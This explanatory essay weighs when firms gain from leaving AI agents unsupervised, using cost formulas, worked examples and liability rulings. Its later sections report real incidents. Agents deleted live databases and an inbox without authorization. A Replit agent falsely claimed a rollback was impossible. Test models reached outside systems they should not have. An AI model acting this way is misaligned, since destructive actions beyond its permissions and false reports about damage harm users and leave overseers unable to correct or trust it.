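# Where Fully Autonomous AI Agents Pay Off for Firms: Cheap Failures, Narrow Tasks and Human Review

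## What is the claim about where autonomous agents pay off?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. The tools may be a web browser, a company's order database, a payment system or a programming environment. An early example is Operator, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released to some American subscribers in January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) says it uses its own web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. Economists have since begun to ask what happens if firms let agents work unattended. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey chapter for a handbook on the economics of AI, considers a coming decade in which agents plan and carry out long, complex tasks "with little direct oversight from humans".

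The claim is that a firm gains from fully autonomous agents only where their failures are cheap or their tasks are narrow, and that in all other work it has to keep people reviewing what the agents do. Leaving an agent unattended saves the wages of whoever would have watched it, but then nobody is there to stop its mistakes. The claim is about a firm's costs, and how far it is true depends a good deal on what "autonomous", "cheap" and "narrow" mean.

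### Autonomy and supervision

Writers use "autonomous" loosely, so a published scale helps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, ranks agents by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the agent does the planning and most of the work, and consults the user about preferences or expert questions. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent turns to them only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

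The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple task. This is useful for an argument about profit because a firm can then choose how much autonomy to allow for each kind of work. The essay says the risks of level 5 "may outweigh the benefits in most cases". It allows for exceptions, such as a closed test environment, where failures cost little because the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

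The distinction that matters for a firm's costs is between supervised and fully autonomous agents. An agent is supervised if a person approves its actions or checks its results before they take effect, and fully autonomous otherwise. This distinction does not exactly match the five levels. A level 5 agent that writes a market report on its own is still supervised if a manager reads the report before anyone relies on it. A level 4 agent is supervised for the actions it must ask about and fully autonomous for the rest.

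The check also has to exist outside the agent's instructions. In the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. This worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything while Yue ran to the computer to stop it. Without the instruction, the agent was in practice fully autonomous, although Yue believed it was supervised.

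### One refund request, handled twice

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a $60 refund. The shop's agent reads the message, searches the order database for the customer's name, reads the returns policy and concludes that it covers the damage. It then calls the payment tool with an order number and an amount, and sends a confirmation email. Now suppose the customer has two orders on file and the agent picks the wrong one, for a $600 espresso machine.

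If the agent is fully autonomous, the $600 leaves the shop's account as soon as the agent calls the payment tool. The shop may notice the mistake when the customer writes back or when somebody reconciles the month's payments, or it may never notice. Recovering the money then takes an awkward email and some staff time, and may not work.

If the agent is supervised, the same call only places a proposed refund in a queue. A clerk opens it, sees the complaint next to the order, notices that this is not a kettle and corrects the amount. That takes two minutes and costs the shop a dollar at $30 an hour. But the clerk spends those two minutes on every request, including the ones the agent got right, and customers have to wait for their turn. On a bad afternoon, the clerk may also miss the error and approve the $600.

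The shop can set supervision separately for each of the agent's actions. The agency Gigabit describes a refund agent set up this way in a blog post. The agent reads the ticket, finds the order, checks the policy and drafts a decision unattended, because these steps are low-stakes and reversible. Only refunds above a threshold wait for approval. The agent sends standard confirmation emails on its own, but a person approves custom ones. With a threshold of $100, a correct kettle refund would go through at once, and the $600 error would wait for the clerk's approval.

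### The argument in five steps

Set out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. An agent fails on some share of its tasks, meaning that its result is wrong or harmful.
2. A failure that nobody catches in time costs the firm money. This includes harm to customers that comes back to the firm as complaints, claims or lost business.
3. Checking costs money too, and the firm pays for every result a person checks, whether or not anything was wrong with it.
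4. Leaving the agent alone therefore pays only where the losses that checking would have prevented are smaller than the cost of checking. That is the case where failures are cheap, or where the task is so narrow that they are rare.
5. In all other work, a firm that uses an agent has to keep human review.

A cheap failure is usually small, quickly noticed and reversible. A narrow task has few steps, a limited set of permitted actions, predictable inputs and a clear test of success. For example, refunding a damaged item under a written policy is a fairly narrow task, unlike keeping a customer happy.

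The first three steps are hard to dispute, so most of the argument's difficulties are in the last two. Cheapness lowers the loss from each failure and narrowness lowers the number of failures, so a firm can make up for a lack of one with more of the other. This resolves an apparent contradiction between two people in Goldman's article. Yoav Shoham, a cofounder of AI21 Labs, thinks agents work best on tasks that are low-risk, cheap to get wrong and loosely defined, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight in search of interesting tidbits. Shyamal Anadkat, who used to work on applied AI at OpenAI, said that most successful agents either check in with people frequently or keep to tightly bounded, well-defined tasks. Shoham is describing work where failures can be frequent because they hardly matter, while Anadkat is describing work where they have to be rare. Narrowness is therefore not enough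 by itself. If one wrong payment could bankrupt the firm, an agent that gets only one payment in ten thousand wrong may still need a reviewer.

For the same reason, a success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent is ready to deploy. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, gives the example of an agent that is right on 80% of cases. Whether that agent is ready depends on how reliable the workflow needs it to be, how much human oversight it takes to reach that reliability, and what the oversight costs.

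Step 5 leaves out the option of not using an agent at all. Sometimes a firm should instead give the work to an employee or to ordinary software that follows fixed rules. In *The Checking Problem*, a study of AI in regulated finance, Ahuja (2026) observes that a tool pays off even under full review when checking an output costs much less than producing it, but not when checking costs nearly as much as deciding. So keeping review is necessary for using the agent safely, but it doesn't guarantee that the supervised agent will be worth the expense.

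The claim is that fully autonomous agents pay off when failures are cheap or tasks are narrow. When neither condition holds, the firm falls back on human review. Review is sometimes listed as a third case where autonomous agents pay off, which is misleading because an agent whose results a person checks first is by definition not fully autonomous. A company that reports savings from agents whose work its staff approve has therefore shown only that supervised agents can pay off.

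The short version of the claim is about firms, but cheapness and narrowness are properties of tasks. Ahuja tested four language models on six kinds of document work that financial firms do every day and scored each element of the output. Accuracy was 100% for extracting fixed fields from fund documents, 98.3% for screening names against a reference list, 88.9% for classifying clients under European financial rules, and 79.9% for reconciling a closing balance with a log of transactions. These four tasks used clean, computer-generated documents and involved no long chains of actions, so the figures probably overstate how accurate the models would be in practice. A single back office may do all four tasks, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is "the kind of firm" that profits from autonomy. It is more accurate to say that a firm gains from full autonomy on the part of its work where failures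 are cheap or rare, and that how much it gains depends on how big that part is.

### Where the argument comes from

One part of the claim comes from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who sorts tasks by difficulty and stakes. In 2025 he analysed an attempt to have the AI agent Operator handle an expense report. According to the blog post *Agent Failure Modes*, easy tasks with high stakes are better left to existing conventional automation. Complex tasks with low stakes suit an agent because its mistakes do little damage and are easy to correct. Agents can also handle tasks of medium difficulty with human oversight, and the post considers these the practical use for the agents of the time.

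This sorting includes cheap failures and human review, but it doesn't treat narrow tasks as a place for agents. The nearest group is the easy tasks, which go to ordinary software. This is awkward for the claim, because a task narrow enough to trust an agent with may also be narrow enough for a script, which is cheaper and does the same thing every time. The agent's advantage would have to lie in tasks that permit few actions but involve messy input, like refund requests in customers' own words. The placement of tasks is also dated. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025, and agents have improved considerably since then, so some tasks that were hard are now of medium difficulty. Difficulty and stakes are still reasonable things to sort by.

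Two consultants, Reeve and Behrens, give the clearest version of the advice about narrow scope in *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, a July 2025 article for Oliver Wyman. They separate "discovery" tasks, where mistakes do little harm and an occasional good idea is very valuable, from "trust" tasks, where even a small error can be disastrous. Trust tasks include credit risk assessment, regulatory compliance and financial advice to customers. They recommend a narrow, well-defined scope, strong constraints and human oversight for trust tasks because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time gets through five steps only about a third of the time. They add that for most business processes, reliability below 99% means checking every output, which cancels the efficiency gain.

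That 99% is a rule of thumb, and it fits poorly with the cost argument, under which the bar should rise with the cost of a failure. It is far too strict for overnight web reading and may be too lax for large payments. Still, this article comes closest to containing all the elements of the claim, though it combines them differently. Reeve and Behrens want narrow scope in addition to oversight, whereas in the claim narrow scope replaces oversight. They also say outright that trust tasks are not for autonomous agents. Even in discovery work, they picture teams reviewing the output and discarding most of it. They expect more automation once firms have collected data from their experts' decisions, but read strictly, they don't currently recommend full autonomy for any task.

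The cost reasoning has its own history. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, subtract the costs of human involvement and errors from the value of successful work, and expect the best amount of human involvement to shrink as agents improve. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, models how an agent's costs grow with the length of the task, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the expected harm of an unreviewed action against the cost of reviewing it. Liebau (2026), in *When should we let an autonomous AI agent do the work?*, looks at agents that make purchases and finds a middle band where they pay off. Below it, payment fees consume the value of the task, and above it, the parts of the job depend on one another so heavily that verifying them costs more than having a capable person do the work. But Liebau assumes that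 another AI does the verifying, so this is not quite the cost of human review.

None of these authors states the whole argument. The cost models explain why a firm would review only some work, but they don't separate tasks where failure is cheap, narrow tasks and everything else. Kapoor and the two consultants make that division but don't compare the costs.

### A different claim in similar words

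The economic argument is easy to confuse with a moral one. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people increase as users give an agent more control, and that the most serious risks include loss of life. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. By "fully autonomous" they mean a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. A refund agent with a fixed set of tools would not qualify even if nobody reviewed its refunds, while a coding agent free to write and run any program might qualify even if an engineer inspected the finished product.

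The two claims also differ in which harms they include. A firm's loss per failure includes harm to other people only to the extent that it also hurts the firm. If an agent leaks a stranger's private information and nobody traces the leak, the firm loses nothing, while Mitchell and colleagues would count the harm in full. Full autonomy can therefore be profitable and still be wrong by their standard. Both arguments favour keeping people involved in risky work, but as failures become rarer, the economic case for review weakens task by task. The moral case would partly survive, because Mitchell and colleagues also worry about outsiders hijacking an agent and about systems that can override human control.

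## When is an unsupervised agent the cheapest choice?

A firm can give a task to a fully autonomous agent, a supervised agent or an employee. Which is cheapest depends on what the work costs, how often each option fails and what the failures cost. For example, a wholesaler might want a one-page background note on every company that applies to become a customer. An employee needs about an hour to write one. An agent can search the company register, read the news and write the note in a few minutes, but it sometimes mixes up two firms with similar names.

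### What each option costs

Running the agent on one task costs c, which is mostly the fee to the company that provides the model. The agent fails on a share p of its tasks, and a failure that nobody catches costs the firm L on average. If the agent is supervised, the firm also pays r for a person to check each result. The reviewer catches a share d of the failures, and each of those costs f to repair. The rest slip through and cost L as before. An employee costs w in wages and fails on a share h of tasks. The average costs per task are then:

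- Fully autonomous agent: c + pL
- Supervised agent: c + r + p[df + (1 − d)L]
- Employee: w + hL

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, includes a version of the supervised formula. It adds the model's fee, the cost of an expert's review and, if the expert judges the model's work worse than a human's, the cost of the expert redoing the task from scratch. In October 2025, an expert's own work cost an average of $361 per task and a review cost $86. GPT-5, which newer models have long since overtaken, won 39% of its comparisons with human work. The expert's wage was 474 times GPT-5's fee, but only 1.18 times the total cost of using GPT-5 once review and redoing were included.

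This version assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, and it leaves out the experts' own mistakes and the cost of any catastrophic mistake. The formulas above include these as d, h and L, but a firm still has to find their values.

### The break-even loss

Supervision adds r to the cost of every task. In return, on a share pd of tasks, the firm pays f for a repair and avoids L. Leaving the agent alone is therefore cheaper than reviewing it when

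pd(L − f) < r

The left side is the average saving from review per task, and the right side is the cost of review. Solving for L gives the break-even loss, f + r/(pd). If an uncaught failure costs more than this, the firm should pay for review.

The running cost c appears in both agents' formulas, so it drops out of the rule. Liebau warns that AI companies sell their models well below cost, and that some automation will stop paying when prices rise. Firms would then give some tasks back to employees, but the higher prices wouldn't change which of the remaining agents need a reviewer.

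Simpler versions of the rule are common. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, an answer goes to a reviewer whenever the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. This is the rule above, assuming that review is perfect and repairs are free. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review. It concludes that a firm shouldn't set the same confidence threshold for every field on a form, because a wrong account number may cost far more than a misspelt street. In 1986 the American statistician W. Edwards Deming advised manufacturers to inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeded the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a bad one through, and otherwise to inspect none.

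### A worked example

Suppose, using figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, that the wholesaler's agent costs $1 per note and gets 5% of notes wrong. Staff time costs $40 an hour. A reviewer spends nine minutes on each note, which costs $6, and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Repairing a wrong note takes 15 minutes, which costs $10. An employee who writes the notes instead costs $40 per note and gets 2% wrong.

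Dividing the $6 for review by 0.05 × 0.8 gives $150, and adding the $10 repair gives a break-even loss of $160.

Suppose two departments want the notes. The sales team uses them to prepare for phone calls, where a wrong note wastes half an hour and costs $20. The credit team uses them to decide how much credit to give a customer, where a wrong note costs $1,000 on average.

| | Cost per note | Sales: loss of $20 | Credit: loss of $1,000 |
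|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous agent | $1 + 0.05L | $2.00 | $51.00 |
| Supervised agent | $7.40 + 0.01L | $7.60 | $17.40 |
| Employee | $40 + 0.02L | $40.40 | $60.00 |

The sales team should run the agent without review, since a $6 review would save it only 40 cents. The same review saves the credit team $39.60. Both teams use the same agent for the same task, with the same failure rate, and differ only in how they use the note.

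In the credit column, the fully autonomous agent is cheaper than the employee. A manager who compared only those two would choose full autonomy and spend $33.60 more per note than necessary. The autonomous agent is cheaper than the employee until a failure costs $1,300, which is the $39 difference in running cost divided by the difference in failure rates. When a failure costs between $160 and $1,300, full autonomy costs less than the employee but more than an agent with human review.

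*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison in minutes. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. The analyst doesn't have to guess how long a defect takes, because each firm can compare its own figure with this break-even point.

The employee is never the cheapest choice in the table because only 1% of the agent's notes are still wrong after review, compared with 2% of the employee's. But if review caught only half of the agent's failures, 2.5% of its notes would still be wrong, and the employee would become the cheapest choice once a failure cost more than $6,550.

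If a better model cuts the agent's failure rate from 5% to 1%, the break-even loss rises from $160 to $760. Review then finds something to fix in fewer than one note in a hundred, so each catch has to save more to cover the cost of reviewing. The credit team should still review at $1,000 per failure, but doing so saves $1.92 per note, down from $33.60. If review became cheaper instead, more work would be worth reviewing. At the original 5% failure rate, halving the cost of review to $3 would lower the break-even loss to $85.

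### Reviewing only some of the work

If every note is equally likely to be wrong, the rule gives the same answer for each one, so the firm should review all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches this result for independent errors. It also finds that partial review can be best when errors propagate, because a check at one point keeps errors out of the work that follows.

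Partial review also makes sense when a firm can tell in advance which results are risky. Suppose a tenth of the applicants share a name with another company. The agent gets 41% of their notes wrong and 1% of the others, which still averages 5%. At a loss of $300 per failure, reviewing none of the notes costs an average of $16 per note, reviewing all of them costs $10.40, and reviewing only the notes for applicants with shared names costs $7.09.

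An agent's cost therefore depends almost as directly on how well its own signals identify its failures as on its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites deployment research in *READY or Not*, where two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

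*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) applies this choice to single decisions within a case. Its cost formula includes a low cost for each decision the agent makes alone, a higher cost for each one it passes to a person, and a penalty for each error in the decisions it keeps. When the agent keeps more decisions, the firm spends less on people but incurs more penalties. A firm that uses such a formula can apply the same break-even test to each decision, using that decision's own chance of failure, instead of relying on one break-even loss for the whole job.

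### From one task to a whole firm

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of setting up the agent. The wholesaler has to connect it to the company register and the customer database, write its instructions, test it and train the staff who use it. If all this costs F and the wholesaler produces n notes, set-up adds F/n to the cost of each note.

A fully autonomous agent saves $38.40 on each of the sales team's notes compared with an employee, so a firm that spends $400,000 on set-up recovers the money after about 10,400 notes. A wholesaler with 1,000 applicants a month reaches that number in less than a year. One with 50 applicants a month would need more than 17 years, and the software would be obsolete long before then. Only the larger firm gains from the agent, even though both have the same task and face the same risk.

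The same calculation applies to small sums as well as large ones. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compares two ways of checking a web agent's work automatically. A model can judge each result afresh, or it can write a reusable checking program. Writing the program costs a few cents, and in the median case it recovered this cost after ten or twelve uses, depending on the model.

Set-up costs can also change which kind of agent a firm should build. At a $20 loss, a supervised agent needs about 12,200 notes to repay the same $400,000, somewhat more than the autonomous one. At a $1,000 loss, the supervised agent needs only 9,400 notes, while the autonomous one needs 44,400. Removing the reviewer may also add to the set-up cost, because the firm will want more testing and better safeguards first. If those cost $50,000, the sales team, which saves $5.60 on each note it doesn't review, needs another 8,900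 notes to recover the money. A small firm may therefore be right to keep reviewing work that a large firm doesn't, even though the failures are equally cheap.

### How this differs from the task-based model of automation

Economists usually study automation with a task-based model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed into its current form. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by labour or capital, meaning machines and software. Workers differ in skill, and each group is better at some tasks than at others. Each task goes to the group of workers or the capital that can do it at the lowest cost. A group's cost for a task is its wage divided by its productivity at that task, and the cost of capital is calculated the same way.

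Liebau points out that this comparison has no term for verifying the work. Using it, the wholesaler would compare $1 per note for the agent with $40 for the employee and give the agent every note, including the credit team's. Adjusting productivity for failures by counting only correct notes hardly helps, because the agent still costs $1.05 per correct note and the employee $40.82. The adjustment treats a wrong note as a missing one, but a wrong note in the credit department does $1,000 of damage.

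Acemoglu and colleagues say in a footnote that machines may need operators, and that their conclusions hold as long as the operators' share is small. That seems reasonable for welding robots, but for the wholesaler's supervised agent, review makes up $6 of the $7.60 that a sales note costs. The task-based model is meant to explain wages and employment across whole economies, so none of this refutes it. A firm can still follow the model's logic and give each task to the cheapest option, as long as it counts review and failures in the cost.

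*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) adds checking to the model. Production is a sequence of steps, and a person who gives a step to AI has to check the output and ask again until it is right. If a check takes time t and the AI succeeds with probability q, the step takes t/q on average. The AI can also do several steps in a row with a single check at the end, which saves checks but requires the whole run to succeed.

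One of their examples has three steps, on which the AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm picks the faster method for each step separately, it does the first two by hand, and the total comes to 35.4 units of time. Giving all three to the AI with one check at the end takes 15.6 units, even though about three attempts in four fail, because the check is much quicker than doing the work by hand.

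Demirer and colleagues call the unchecked steps inside such a run "automated". But a person checks the end of every run, so the agent is always supervised by the definitions used here. Their model has no L because no failure gets past the check. A firm can therefore use the model to decide how much work an agent should do between checks, and the break-even loss to decide whether to check at all.

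### What the rule assumes

A firm has to estimate the failure rate, which the rule takes as known. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing can't establish that rate in advance. Developers build agents to handle situations without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and thorough testing costs more than most firms can afford.

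The alternative is to audit real work, and Lijo shows how much of it a firm needs. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a firm must check about 3/p pieces of work in a row without finding a failure. The credit team should stop reviewing only if the agent fails on less than 0.76% of notes, so it needs 394 clean notes in a row, which would cost under $2,400 to audit at $6 each. A bigger obstacle than the cost is that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, good enough to be left alone, would get through 394 audits without a failure only about one time in seven. The firm also has to start again when it changes the model or the kind of note.

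These audits only work if failures are independent, and often they aren't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how an agent that stores a wrong fact goes on using it, so that one error causes several more. When failures cluster, 394 clean notes from a quiet month are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the week when the company register changes its format. Clustering doesn't change the average number of failures, which is all the cost formulas use, but it can raise the loss per failure. A wholesaler that could absorb one bad credit decision every few days might not survive a hundred in a week.

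The agent and the reviewer may also fail on the same notes. If two company names are similar enough to fool the agent, they may fool the reviewer too, and the detection rate will then be lowest on the notes that most need checking. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly "correct" 1% of the good notes, and each of these errors costs as much as any other failure, the break-even loss at a 5% failure rate rises from $160 to about $210. At a 1% failure rate, review would never pay, however large the loss, because reviewers would spoil more notes than they fixed.

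The loss per failure, L, also has to be a meaningful average. If most of it comes from rare, very large losses, a firm can go years without seeing one and set L far too low.

Finally, the break-even rule counts only the firm's own losses. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but cost more to verify than anyone will pay. They argue that firms will deploy unverified agents there because the firms keep the gains while much of the harm falls on others. The break-even rule also favors full autonomy whenever review costs the firm more than it is worth to the firm, even if others bear much of the harm.

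Suppose a wrong credit note does $1,000 of damage, but $900 of it falls on the applicant, whom the wholesaler has confused with a bankrupt company. The wholesaler's own loss is $100, which is below the break-even loss of $160, so it drops the review and saves $2.40 per note. Applicants lose an extra $36 per note on average. Catalini and colleagues go too far in treating unverified work as worthless, since 95% of the wholesaler's unreviewed notes are right. But their argument does show that the break-even test leaves out damage the firm doesn't bear. The wholesaler would go back to reviewing every note if the law made it pay the whole $1,000.

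## What makes an agent's failure cheap?

The wholesaler's sales team could leave its agent alone because a wrong note cost an assumed $20, well below the break-even loss of $160. The actual cost of a failure depends on five properties: how much is at stake in each affected case, how soon somebody notices, whether the firm can reverse the damage, how far the damage spreads, and who bears the loss.

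### Five properties of a cheap failure

A rough estimate of the firm's loss combines all five:

loss = damage per case × number of cases × share the firm can't reverse × share the firm bears + cost of cleaning up

Small stakes reduce the damage per case. Quick detection and limited spread both reduce the number of cases, the first by limiting how long a failure lasts and the second by limiting how many people it reaches. Each of the other two properties affects a separate factor.

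Suppose an agent runs a furniture shop's advertising and lists a $30 lamp at $20, and five customers an hour order one. If somebody notices after two hours, the shop has sold ten lamps and lost $100. If the mistake happens on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, 60 hours later, the shop has sold 300 lamps and lost $3,000. If half of those orders haven't shipped, cancelling them would reduce the loss to $1,500, plus the staff time for 150 apologetic emails. But part of the loss would then fall on the customers, who wouldn't get the lamps they ordered.

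Since the factors multiply, one very small factor can make a failure cheap even if the others are large. A wrong payment of $50,000 does little harm if the bank returns it within the hour. But a firm that relies on a single factor has no protection if it misjudges that factor.

### Four kinds of work

The table applies the five properties to four jobs that firms might give to an agent.

| | Stakes | Detection | Reversal | Spread | Who bears the loss |
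|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement variants | A small test budget | Hours or days for a dull advert, much longer for a false one | The firm can withdraw the advert, but people have seen it | Everyone who sees the advert | The firm if it is dull, customers if it is false |
| Sales leads | Half an hour of staff time | At the first phone call | Drop the lead | One salesperson, unless the agent also contacts the leads | Mostly the firm |
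| Code in an isolated copy | Computing and staff time | Minutes, if tests cover the fault | Delete the copy | None, if the copy is really isolated | The firm |
| Payments | The amount paid | When the recipient complains or somebody reconciles the accounts | Depends on the recipient | Every payment made under the same misread rule | The firm if it pays too much, the recipient if it pays too little |

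A draft advertisement does no harm until someone publishes it. If an agent writes 50 drafts and a marketer picks three, the marketer is supervising the agent. A fully autonomous agent would publish the variants itself, each on a budget of perhaps a few dollars. Dull variants would soon show up in the click figures. But a variant that advertises a discount the shop doesn't offer may get excellent click figures, so the usual test of an advert misses the more expensive failure.

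Finding sales leads is similar to preparing the wholesaler's background notes. A bad lead wastes a phone call, and the salesperson finds out during the call. The agent can also overlook a good customer, which may be a bigger loss, but a reviewer who sees only the finished list wouldn't notice the omission. Review is therefore less worthwhile than the size of that loss suggests. It becomes more worthwhile if the agent writes to the leads itself, because its mistakes then reach people outside the firm.

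Writing code in an isolated copy of a program is the clearest example of work where failure is cheap. An agent can break the copy repeatedly, and the firm loses only some computing time when it deletes it. If the firm wants to use the code, an engineer can inspect it before it goes live, so the agent is autonomous only while it works in the copy. Without that inspection, isolation only delays any failure until the code is in use.

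Payments do badly on most of the properties, but the potential loss depends on the amount, so an approval threshold like the refund agent's helps. The threshold doesn't protect the shop against repeated small errors. An agent that misreads the returns policy could issue a thousand wrong $15 refunds before the end of the month.

A firm that fits this category has plenty of work where it already expects to discard most of the results. For example, an online furniture retailer might test hundreds of adverts a week, giving each a small budget and checking the sales figures the next morning. It has enough cash to absorb a bad week, and its agents can't reach the customer database or the bank account. A consumer lender could run the same software with the same failure rate and face much more serious consequences, because a loan advert that leaves out a fee may break the law.

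### One disaster in a thousand failures

The break-even rule uses the average loss per failure, and a rare disaster can make up most of that average. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost $20 each and the remaining one costs $500,000. The average loss is

0.999 × $20 + 0.001 × $500,000 ≈ $520

That is more than three times the break-even loss of $160, even though almost every failure is cheap. If the wholesaler's other figures stayed the same, a fully autonomous agent would cost $27 per note and a supervised one would cost $12.60.

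The firm may not see this in its records for a long time. At 1,000 notes a month and a 5% failure rate, the agent fails 50 times a month, so a disaster happens once every 20 months on average. The chance of a first year without one is about 55%. A manager looking back on such a year would find 600 failures at $20 each and conclude that review wasn't worth the money.

Waiting for more evidence doesn't help much. The average falls below $160 only if fewer than one failure in about 3,600 is a disaster. By the rule of thumb Lijo uses for audits, the firm would need to see some 10,700 failures without a disaster to be 95% confident of that. At 50 failures a month, this would take almost 18 years.

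A firm therefore has to work out the worst case from what the agent can do. It can list the accounts, files and people the agent can reach, and estimate what the most damaging action would cost. If a spending cap or a properly isolated system limited the worst-case loss to $50,000, the average loss would fall to about $70, and the firm could again let the agent run unsupervised.

Even a correct average can mislead a small firm. A $500,000 loss would close a business with $300,000 in the bank before it could recover the money by saving a few dollars on each of the next hundred thousand tasks. Its creditors would bear the rest of the loss.

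### Failures that looked cheap

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit, whose software lets people build programs by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes to live systems.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. The technology site The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The failure was reversible, but Lemkin had believed the agent's account of the damage. A firm that counts on reversibility needs staff who know how to restore the data without asking the agent.

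Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The company also began to separate development databases, which programmers use for testing, from live ones. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent can't modify the live database. But if the agent deletes a column from the development database, the live database also loses that column when the user publishes the app.

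A similar failure in April 2026 did more damage. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a coding agent for a routine job in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent had a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the copy. The deletion destroyed the live database and its backups, which the cloud provider, Railway, kept on the same volume.

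The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. In the meantime, PocketOS's customers reconstructed their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Quick detection could do little to limit the damage, because the agent did all of it in nine seconds.

This job would have looked safe in the table above because it was code work in a copy, but the agent could get credentials that worked outside the copy. The provider's settings mattered as much as the agent's mistake. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the company would keep volumes for 48 hours after they were deleted through its programming interface. Volumes deleted through the website already had that protection. The same mistake would now do much less damage.

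Isolation also failed in cybersecurity tests that AI companies ran in 2026. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to configuration errors that gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them, and they gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

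The Knight Institute essay's exception for closed test environments therefore holds only if the environment is actually closed. Anthropic also took until August to discover one of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases and found none as serious.

### Liability for what an agent does

When an agent harms somebody outside the firm, the law largely determines how much of the loss the firm must cover. An early ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page where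 the airline ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer one wrong sentence next to a link to the right answer. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. The error also took up staff time, through months of emails and the work of defending the claim.

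The airline never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. It also only gave information, so it wasn't an agent in the sense used here. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. If a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer about refunds, it would be hard to argue that the company isn't responsible when its agent wrongly refuses one.

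California has put a similar principle into a statute. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't use the defense that the AI caused it autonomously. They may still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A firm in California that removes its human reviewers therefore saves their wages but gains no legal protection from their absence.

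Companies aren't always liable for what their AI systems say. In June 2025 a Chinese user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When Liang objected, the system's reply promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the court ruled that an AI can't make legally binding statements of its own and that the developer hadn't authorized this one to speak for the company. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed and that Chinese courts now base liability for such systems on fault.

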